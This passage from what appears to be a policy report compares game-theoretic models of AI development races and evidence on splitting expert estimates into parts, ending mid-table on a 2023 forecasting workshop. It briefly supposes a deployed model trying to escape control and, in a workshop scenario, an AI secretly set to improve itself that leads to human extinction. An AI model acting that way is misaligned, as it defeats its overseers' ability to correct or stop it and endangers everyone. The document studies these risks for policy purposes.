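*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

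The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all n teams choose the same s. If one team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to that team, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

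More teams and more enmity both raise this risk. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. The paper also solves the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone's capability is public. Its formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2, which means that capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions:

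| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |
| Only their own | 33 percent | 67 percent | 19 percent | 44 percent |
| Everyone's | 42 percent | 67 percent | 23 percent | 45 percent |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, so it is only as safe as its lead allows. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't react this way, so they are always the safest.

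The other patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability, strong teams take full precautions and only weak ones take risks. A disaster then requires every team to be weak, which is less likely with more teams. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. When both μ and e are low, making capabilities public can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, making them public lowers the risk from 56 percent to 42 percent.

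Armstrong and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage teams to merge and to trust one another. This is reasonable advice for most of the cases they study. But their model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and it includes no second AI. It also leaves out time, so it can't be used to judge whether a slower race would be safer.

### Whether more companies make the race more dangerous

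In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes "doom" more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda, one of the economists behind the model, explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

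When each firm has more resources, such as computing power, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the same threshold number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm can invest in both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, even though it would slow development.

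A year earlier, one of the same economists had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) assumes an unknown limit beyond which the technology destroys everyone. The risk depends only on the most reckless developer, because it would cross the limit first. The others then have no reason to hold back, so in equilibrium all developers are equally reckless. The danger arises once there are two competitors, but adding more reduces it, because a small gain in strength is less likely to decide the winner when there are many competitors.

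That result depends on how much the developers want to win. In Polborn's formula, two developers are more dangerous than three only if the most reckless one values the prize less than it fears the catastrophe, and three are more dangerous if it values the prize more. A panel judging a merger therefore needs to assess how much the most reckless developer values winning compared with avoiding catastrophe, and whether the danger comes from that developer, the winner or all of them together.

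In Gan's race model, every lab adds to a shared hazard. Each chooses what share of its *compute*, meaning its chips, data centers and electricity, to put into capability research. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much the labs prefer earlier rewards. The *contest sensitivity* κ measures how much a head start helps a lab win the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. For three labs the sum is 0.083. Discounting contributes 0.0025 and the prize contributes 0.075. The other 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Anyone setting one binding speed for all the labs would need to weigh only the 0.0025, since one of them wins the prize however slowly they all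 go.

In the model, three racing labs complete the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. If they all follow the common rule that is best for them jointly, the takeoff takes 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. The difference is so large partly because this rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of compute. If a common rule may delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent. With two racing labs the risk is 53 percent, and with four or five it is 81 percent.

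These results don't show how hard real labs race, because Gan chose κ so that three labs would put exactly half their compute into capability research. If the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ produces that outcome. The results are more useful for comparing policies within the model. When one lab alone cuts its research share to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds every lab.

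Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about one company slowing down first. According to UChicago Harris, they find that a credible commitment by one company should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint if the prize is large enough relative to the labs' other value, and speed up if it is smaller. His baseline is exactly on the boundary between these two cases, so the model gives little reason to expect either response.

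He also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model the race continues as before. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The audits might still reduce risk by improving safety work, but in the model the labs respond to such improvements by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, risk falls from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but only to 66 percent once the labs speed up.

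### Secrecy in a race and in a truce

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance over time while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a danger that grows with the gap. The firms have more trouble keeping to a safe pace if they can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous, which seems to count against making companies disclose what their models can do.

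The difference seems to come from what the firms can do with the information. Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to take fewer. Firms that interact over time can also see when a rival starts to speed up and respond, which makes restraint less risky for each firm. A disclosure law might therefore help firms maintain mutual restraint but make a race more dangerous if they are already in one.

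Fudenberg and Koh also find that, in the main class of equilibria they study, firms always race if the danger is low and always pace themselves if it is high, while either is possible in between. This complicates a decomposed estimate, because evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought would raise the baseline hazard but could also end the race. In the middle range, firms could do either under the same law, and the model doesn't give a probability for each outcome.

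### Why slowing down can add risk

Most race models treat speed as dangerous. Whether it is depends on the balance between state hazard, from models in use, and step hazard, from each advance. Let F be capability, running from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, and let t′(F) be the time spent per unit of capability. If safety research achieves nothing, the total hazard is

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF.

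The function h(F) is the state hazard per month at capability F, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. Speed appears only in the first integral, so halving speed doubles the total state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the takeoff has ten steps, each with a step hazard of 0.03, and that the models in use add 0.01 a month. At two months per step, the total hazard is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, a 39 percent risk. At four months per step, it is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, a 50 percent risk. The slowdown reduces risk only if safety research in the extra 20 months lowers the 0.7 total by more than two sevenths, to below 0.5.

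The formula assumes that a step is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. But Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), write that if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, going faster makes the transition itself more dangerous. The hazard would rise this way if, for instance, hurried developers missed warning signs they would otherwise have caught. A panel that expects this has a reason to favor slowing down even if no new safety research gets done.

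In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the same reasoning to technology in general. If any dangerous technology already exists, stagnation is still risky, and progress can lower risk by producing solutions or by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. This is a good argument against assuming that stopping is always safest, but it applies to technology as a whole. A government could slow frontier AI while letting vaccines and other protective technologies advance.

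*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* compares existential risk from AI with existential risk from other sources. Its guess is that building superintelligent AI in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk of existential catastrophe, and that alignment research would take about 50 years to remove that risk. Each year of delay would then lower AI risk by about one percentage point. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, the essay puts the risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar dangers at only about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times less than the reduction in AI risk from a year's delay.

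The risks from other new technologies are a stronger argument against waiting, because a well-aligned superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics or dangerous nanotechnology. Ord's figures for such risks add up to about 8 percent this century. Spread evenly, that is only about 0.08 points a year, so delay looks worthwhile unless the danger is concentrated in the next few years or the guess of one point is far too high. The result depends most on that guess, which is also the weakest part of the calculation.

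The essay treats superintelligence as a single step, so AI adds no state hazard before superintelligence arrives. Gan's baseline assigns half of the full-speed hazard to AI models already in use, so delay in his model prolongs exposure to a hazard that the essay leaves out. Experts asked about "state risk" could easily give very different answers, because some may be thinking of asteroids and others of a deployed model trying to escape control.

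Delay can also change the other channels. One concern in the essay is a *hardware overhang*, in which chips become so cheap and powerful that many small groups can build a dangerous system. A slowdown that doesn't cover hardware might therefore reduce the speed hazard while increasing the number of frontier actors.

### Equations for capability, knowledge and danger

In Gan's model of *risk ceilings* (limits on the monthly hazard) and deadlines, three equations link the speed of development to what safety researchers learn and to the danger that remains. One gives the speed of capability gains:

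dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε.

K is total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Gan sets ε to 0.5, so four times as much research compute only doubles the speed. The function φ(F) represents AI speeding up AI research. By the end of the takeoff, the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. As a result, a lab at full speed covers the upper half of the capability range in the last 3 of its 18 months.

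Another equation describes the growth of safety knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ(F) y(s).

Here s is the share of compute used for safety research, and σ(F) is how much knowledge a month of research adds at the usual share of 5 percent. The function y(s) adjusts for other shares, with strongly diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety, 20 times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. This assumption matters for any policy that relies on safety spending, because it means time is often harder to replace than money.

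Knowledge then reduces the hazard, λ:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S).

The bracket contains the state and step hazards before any protection. Adding 0.69 to S halves both at every later level of capability, so what researchers learn from a weak model still protects people from much stronger ones. Summing λ over the takeoff gives the total hazard H.

The crucial number in these equations is σ, the safety productivity, which has not been measured. To fit σ to the AI Futures Project's estimate for a strict safety regime, Gan represents that regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The total hazard must then fall from 1.386 to 0.511, which requires each month of ordinary safety research to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The AI Futures Project did not say its estimate referred to such a pause, so the 8.3 percent could be wrong even if the estimate is right.

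### A worked case with a ceiling and a deadline

Suppose a regulator promises that the combined monthly hazard from all labs will never exceed 0.0492, about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The second promise limits the takeoff to 18 + 12 = 30 months.

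Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it about 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, a lab that puts all its compute into safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or at least 17.2 months in total, which fits within the 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fit implies, no policy can keep both promises, because even 30 months of only safety research would not be enough.

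The 17.2 months are a minimum, since a lab that does only safety research never builds the final model. Gan therefore constructs a policy, *learn-then-replay*, that does both. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and its capabilities do not improve. Compute quadruples in that time. The lab can then follow its original 18-month path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, Gan's results don't establish whether any policy can keep both.

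At a productivity of 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe. Full speed leaves a 75 percent risk at the full fitted productivity, so the comparison slightly favors full speed. In Gan's race model, which uses the same equations, lowering productivity to 0.75 raises the full-speed risk to about 86 percent.

The policy imposes a large loss on customers, who get no AI services for 30 months and so lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. If the regulator could be sure that safety productivity is at least the fitted value, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of initial learning. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, though still about half of the value over the first two years, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Better evidence about safety productivity would therefore benefit customers a lot, even if it didn't lower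 the risk.

The ceiling alone gives little protection. A hazard that stays at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months produces a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does far better because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A panel evaluating such a law would either consider only the ceiling and miss most of the law's possible benefit, or have to guess how far below the ceiling the labs would stay.

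### When the extra time is most useful

In Gan's baseline, the best time to pause is at the start. A 12-month pause then, with the compute from capability research going to safety, lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, because early models are not very dangerous to keep in use and the knowledge gained protects everything that follows. A short pause with only the usual safety research increases the risk if it begins after month 15.9 of 18, because by then the current model is dangerous and there is little left to protect.

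This depends on old knowledge remaining useful. If half of it becomes obsolete over the takeoff and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27 percent, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing immediately. The loss of knowledge matters more for the promises. With half of it lost, learn-then-replay keeps them only if productivity is above the fitted value.

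Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favors a late pause in many cases. In his abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. But he considers the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if superintelligence never arrives, and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The best policy by that standard may not be the one that minimizes the risk, so his result can't supply a multiplier for the speed channel.

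### From a model to a multiplier

Suppose a panel wants a hazard multiplier for a merger that reduces the number of frontier labs from three to two. In Gan's race model, the risk falls from 75 to 53 percent, a multiplier of about 0.54. In the 2013 model, with μ = 2, e = 1 and public capabilities, the multiplier is 0.71. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk falls from 33 percent to zero, a multiplier of 0. If each team knows only its own capability, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the merger raises the hazard, with a multiplier of about 1.9.

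No one can measure μ or e for real companies, so putting one of these numbers into a policy estimate would be a mistake. The models are better used to decide what to ask the experts. Before judging the merger, for example, the panel could discuss whether the companies know how close their rivals are and whether a laggard could still cause a catastrophe. If the experts disagree on either question, their multipliers will differ for a reason they can identify.

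Models can also test whether multiplying the channels' effects together gives accurate estimates. In Gan's race model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety, instead of 5 percent, lowers the racing risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The common rule on speed alone lowers it to 5.8 percent. If a government adopts both, multiplying the two effects gives a risk of 3.3 percent, while the model gives 4.1 percent. Multiplying is fairly accurate here, though it somewhat overstates the combined benefit.

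A single multiplier for slower development fails badly when safety productivity is in doubt, because slowing down can either lower or raise the risk. One rule that Gan studies reserves compute for customers and safety research, which lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. Across ten versions of how safety research might work, the rule lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points. If safety research achieves nothing, the same rule raises the risk by 5.4 points. The experts would have to estimate safety productivity first and then give a speed multiplier for each value they think plausible.

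Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that current models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they can rely on. His own figure depends on the AI Futures Project's holistic estimate, so a panel that averaged the model's result with that estimate would count the same judgment twice.

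## Experiments comparing whole and divided estimates

Experiments can show whether people judge the parts of a problem better than the whole, which algebra and formal models can't. They only work for questions whose answers can be looked up. Researchers usually ask one group the whole question and another group the parts. They then combine the second group's answers and compare both results with the truth.

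### Guessing numbers from an almanac

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon conjectured in 1975 that when an estimate is divided into parts, the errors in the parts tend to cancel out. In the same paper, they tested the method on 151 students at the Wharton School. They asked five questions of increasing difficulty, from how many families lived in the United States to how many postcards Philadelphia high school students had sent in for a chewing-gum contest. Students with the divided version of the postcard question estimated the area's population, the percentage of people in high school, the percentage of those students who took part, and the number of cards each participant sent.

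To compare errors on such different quantities, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. Later work calls this an *error ratio*. A perfect estimate scores 1. If the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5.

The experiment produced 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The decomposed version did significantly better in nine and worse in only one. The gains were largest on the questions the students knew least about. In one group, the median error ratio for families was 1.3 with either method, while for postcards it fell from 831 to 148, a large improvement that still left the typical estimate too inaccurate to be of much use.

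MacGregor and Armstrong (*Judgmental Decomposition*, 1994) found that this success depended on the choice of questions. They suspected that splitting a problem helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people are unsure of. They reanalyzed 15 problems from two earlier studies, including the 1975 one. Splitting had helped with all nine problems of this kind and had no overall effect on the other six. They then ran an experiment in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. The table gives the average error ratios.

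| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
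| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting estimates helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four ordinary ones. Dividing one error ratio by the other for each problem gives a median improvement of about fourfold for the large quantities. For the ordinary ones, the error ratio typically became about one and a half times as large. MacGregor and Armstrong subtracted the ratios instead, which gave a median fall of 19.8 for the large quantities and a median rise of 4.6 for the ordinary ones. They describe the fall as a roughly 20-fold improvement in accuracy. This is a mistake, because a ratio that dropped from 93 to 73 would also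 have fallen by 20.

Splitting helped most with car accidents. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 100,000 to 1.5 million, so at least three quarters of people were too low by a factor of about 16 or more. MacGregor and Armstrong expected this, because people with no feel for very large numbers tend to choose a smaller one that seems more reasonable. When people estimated the parts, the middle half of the results ran from about 1.2 million to 63 million, a wider range that includes the true value. That range implies an average error ratio of at least 2.7, so the published 1.9 seems to be wrong, but the improvement is very large either way.

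Splitting the question worsened estimates most for the number of Argentine immigrants. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, which is reasonable for a true value of 2,800. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000. The median estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of about two. Multiplying the parts made the estimates much worse because people disagreed about each part as much as they did about the whole, and their errors in the parts were not independent.

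MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting a problem successfully. The whole should be hard to estimate, people should make smaller relative errors on the parts than on the whole, and the errors in the parts should not be strongly correlated in the same direction.

Forecasters can't measure their errors in advance, so MacGregor and Armstrong suggest looking at how much people disagree, and using the direct estimate if they disagree less about it. But forecasters following this rule would have rejected the decomposed version for car accidents, because the direct guesses were close together even though they were wrong. The rule could fail in the same way with AI experts who have all read the same forecasts.

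Splitting also made people slightly less overconfident. People who answered directly expected 39 percent of their estimates to be within 10 percent of the truth, but 11 percent were. For those who estimated the parts, the figures were 33 and 9 percent.

### Ranges and probabilities

Almanac questions usually ask for a single number, but a government also needs to know how uncertain an estimate is. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each quantity, including a value they thought the truth had only a 1 percent chance of exceeding. Some people answered directly, some estimated parts the researchers chose, and some chose their own parts. Splitting the question did not significantly improve the central estimates or make the distributions more realistic, but it changed the usual error from underestimation to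 overestimation.

According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants in that study said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Experts on a policy panel may also feel more comfortable estimating the parts, but that comfort is weak evidence that their answers are better.

In *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) had advanced programming students estimate how long they would take to complete whole projects and the subtasks within them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1 percent tails of the students' distributions, which together should contain only about one result in fifty. Splitting the projects did not help, and neither did training in estimation, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did. A panel on AI policy could similarly ask how large and how small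 a multiplier could plausibly be before asking for a best guess.

*The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) tested forecasts of real events, a task much closer to AI policy. The 36 participants gave direct probabilities for compound events, as well as simple and conditional probabilities from which the researchers calculated the compound ones. The calculated forecasts were no better *calibrated* than the direct ones, meaning they were no closer to how often the events happened. They were also no better at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. The participants had no training in forecasting, so experts might benefit more from dividing their estimates.

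Conditional probabilities did help in another experiment, reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. In the decomposed version, they considered a related event and gave a probability for each way it could turn out, and the researchers combined these mathematically. The results were more accurate than direct answers, and more stable when the students repeated the questionnaire. According to the paper, the calculation improved the results by reducing random errors and moderating overly extreme probabilities.

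This explanation makes sense because the calculation is a weighted average. If two conditional probabilities have equal weights and independent errors of the same size, their average has about 30 percent less error than either one. Multiplying estimates increases the error. So instead of asking experts for several multipliers, it may be better to ask for the risk if a law delays development by a year and the risk if it causes no delay, and then weight the two answers. Some of the benefit could also come from asking each person more questions.

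Splitting a question can also show that a person's own judgments contradict each other. *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (Gomez, Rios and colleagues, 2024) describes an April 2019 experiment in which 96 people forecast whether certain public figures would take particular actions within 30 days. One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. After giving a direct probability, participants estimated the action's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which the public figure would go ahead. Someone who thinks the chance of success is above that minimum should also think the action more likely than not. Nearly 64 percent of participants gave forecasts that broke this rule at least once, and few of the contradictions disappeared when participants could revise their direct forecasts.

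The same questions could help a panel predict whether a rival company would also slow down in response to a slowdown. But the panel should decide in advance what to do if the answers conflict. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who had made two conflicting estimates usually settled on a number in between. This approach is simple, but it isn't justified if one method is much worse than the other.

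### How a list of possibilities changes the answer

Whoever splits a question also chooses which possibilities people see. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) found that people judge an event more likely when the question "unpacks" it into specific possibilities, and less likely when the question unpacks the alternative. The probabilities people give to the parts can therefore add up to more than the probability they give to the whole.

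Suppose an expert gives an AI catastrophe a 10 percent chance. Asked separately about catastrophes that begin with a takeover, an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack, the same expert might give each a 5 percent chance, for a total of 15 percent. A panel that lists many kinds of catastrophe but describes the alternative only as "no catastrophe" would probably get a higher baseline than a panel that lists many ways for AI to go well.

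Using the same list to estimate risk with and without the policy should remove some of this bias from the estimated effect. Listing only the ways the policy could help would probably reintroduce it. Tversky and Koehler also found that the bias was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so a panel might estimate how many of 1,000 similar situations would end in catastrophe.

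Listing more examples of an event does not always raise estimates of its probability. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski and his co-authors found no evidence of the increase that support theory predicts, and unpacking an event into unrepresentative examples made people think it less likely. If a questionnaire illustrates AI catastrophe with far-fetched scenarios, experts may give a lower probability than if asked about catastrophe in general.

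### Reviews of the evidence

A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on splitting forecasts into parts, and only a few comparisons with control groups. Many proposals relied on "an act of faith" that splitting must improve accuracy, or on the benefits of an audit trail. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this finding and reaches a similar conclusion.

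The clearest successes in the 2006 review involve time series, such as a company's monthly sales. In a 1990 study by Edmundson, people extrapolated these more accurately after estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that the resulting forecasts were about as good as those of statistical methods. In another study, several special events disturbed a time series at once, and people did better when they estimated each event's effect separately. This is somewhat similar to estimating how a law acts through several channels, but a sales forecaster has past data from normal months to compare against, and nobody has such data for AI catastrophes.

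Lawrence and colleagues also report Goodwin and Wright's warning that splitting can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra questions tire people. Both could happen on an AI policy panel. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes splitting as a method for highly uncertain estimates, including quantities in an unfamiliar unit. In AI policy, however, the parts rather than the whole may be in the unfamiliar unit, since most experts have used probabilities but few have estimated a hazard multiplier.

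The forum post's author notes that splitting a time series is very different from multiplying the probabilities of events that either happen or don't. The author considers Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy and similar arguments decent evidence against multiplying, but changed the post's title after a reader objected that the empirical evidence against it was as weak as the evidence for it. Another reader thought that whether splitting helps must depend on the question and on how people split it, which fits the experiments well. The author also suggests a quick test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, with or without splitting it, and together make 70 forecasts in under six hours.

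### Tests with language models

Language models can answer many more questions than that, so researchers have begun to run such comparisons on them. They usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

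Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, tested PaLM 2, a Google model, on events from a prediction market for Google employees. The model scored 0.122 (lower is better) when simply asked for a probability, and a much worse 0.190 when told to break each event into sub-events first. Most of the difference seems to come from a general bias toward higher probabilities when the model had to write out its reasoning, which hurt its score because most of the events did not happen. When the researchers gave equal weight to events that happened and events that didn't, the scores were 0.196 for the simple request and 0.205 for the sub-event method.

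*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, using 100 forecasting questions. Asking the models to split the event into parts raised the Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.007. Asking for a Fermi estimate, which builds up an answer from rough guesses about its components, raised it by 0.008. Neither change was statistically significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, or revising a starting probability in light of evidence, raised the score by 0.030, a statistically significant change.

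Their follow-up study included a prompt, written by expert forecasters, that resembles the work of an AI policy panel. The models were to think of two or three related statements, estimate the odds of the event if each were true, and then settle on overall odds. In the main analysis, this made the forecasts significantly less accurate, raising the score by 0.023. Current models are far more capable than those in either paper and may make better use of such instructions.

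The best result for splitting questions comes from newer models. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an AI agent write three to five sub-questions for each of 500 questions about real events. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used that material in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The version with sub-questions did better in 94.4 percent of random resamplings of the questions. Bosse and colleagues call the improvement significant, though it falls just short of the usual 95 percent standard.

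The comparison did not test splitting by itself, because the forecasts with sub-questions also had more research behind them, some of it two days newer, and Gemini used the sub-forecasts as background instead of multiplying them. The improvement came entirely from better calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not. An effect this small was hard to detect even with 500 questions, so the forum post's test with 70 forecasts would very probably miss it.

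Splitting also requires choosing the right sub-questions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a *crux* as a sub-question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. For example, a model might wrongly predict that its forecasts of an airline's bankruptcy will depend on the airline's cash, when the forecasts all agree about the cash and disagree about how much a rival's bankruptcy matters.

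The researchers identified cruxes by comparing finished forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and checked them against the cruxes that models predicted. The two sets overlapped less than they would by chance, even for the basketball games, where the models making the predictions had read the same scouting reports as the forecasters.

If human experts have the same difficulty, a panel that chooses its channels in advance may spend most of its time on points that nobody disputes. It could instead collect complete forecasts with reasons and then look for the claims on which the experts disagree. The panel would still miss any mistake that all the experts share.

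### How far the results apply to AI policy

Most of these experiments used students and questions with known answers. None had participants estimate the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, with or without a policy. The results still indicate which parts of an AI policy estimate are most likely to benefit from splitting.

The baseline risk is a fairly good candidate for a divided estimate. Experts and experienced forecasters can differ by a factor of a hundred on the chance of extinction from AI, so a direct estimate could be as far off as the guesses about car accidents. But the large gains in the experiments came from estimating very large numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that very small numbers, such as a one-in-100-million chance of dying from botulism, might be similarly hard to estimate, but they did not test any.

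A policy's effect is a weaker candidate for splitting. In the licensing-law example, the multiplier for takeover probably lies between about 0.2 and 1.6 even if the errors are fully correlated, so a direct guess of 0.6 is unlikely to be wrong by much more than a factor of three. That uncertainty is closer to that of the ordinary quantities in the 1994 experiment, where splitting usually made estimates worse.

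Splitting an estimate is more promising when it lets the panel replace a guess with a fact. The people estimating Argentine immigration could have looked up the US population and avoided one of their errors. A panel can likewise use the records of other licensing systems to estimate how long an AI law would cause delays, but it has no such records for how the delay would affect risk.

A government could test part of the method on its own experts. Before a licensing law takes effect, the government could randomly assign some of them to forecast directly how long the law will delay the next generation of models, and others to forecast how long each stage of the approval process will take. Within a few years it would know which group's forecasts were more accurate. The experiment would have to cover several laws or many separate forecasts to give a clear answer.

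## Expert forecasts of policy effects on intermediate variables

Very few researchers have asked experts how a policy would change a channel such as competition or safety spending. More have asked how the risk would differ if advanced AI arrived sooner or later, or if some alarming event happened first. None of the main studies collects both judgments about the same policy, so none produces a full decomposed estimate. They still provide numbers for individual steps between policy and risk, and enough time has passed to check a few of those estimates.

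### A workshop on policies and their effects

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in 2023 for about 20 people. The institute is a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. The organizers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI had advanced, whether one system dominated, and whether labs and countries cooperated. In one scenario, society had chosen to stop at about the level of GPT-5. In another, a company had secretly set an AI to improve itself, and humanity was extinct.

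Experts then listed developments that would push the world toward each scenario. For the twenty or so most important ones, the organizers and experts identified relevant US policies and agreements between labs, and turned these into forecasting questions. Teams of technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters answered them, with only five or six forecasters per question on average. Aldred gives the median answers but warns against treating them as authoritative.

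Most of the questions were conditional. The main results were:

| Event | Condition | Chance without the condition | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 frontier actors in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 51 percent | 68 percent |
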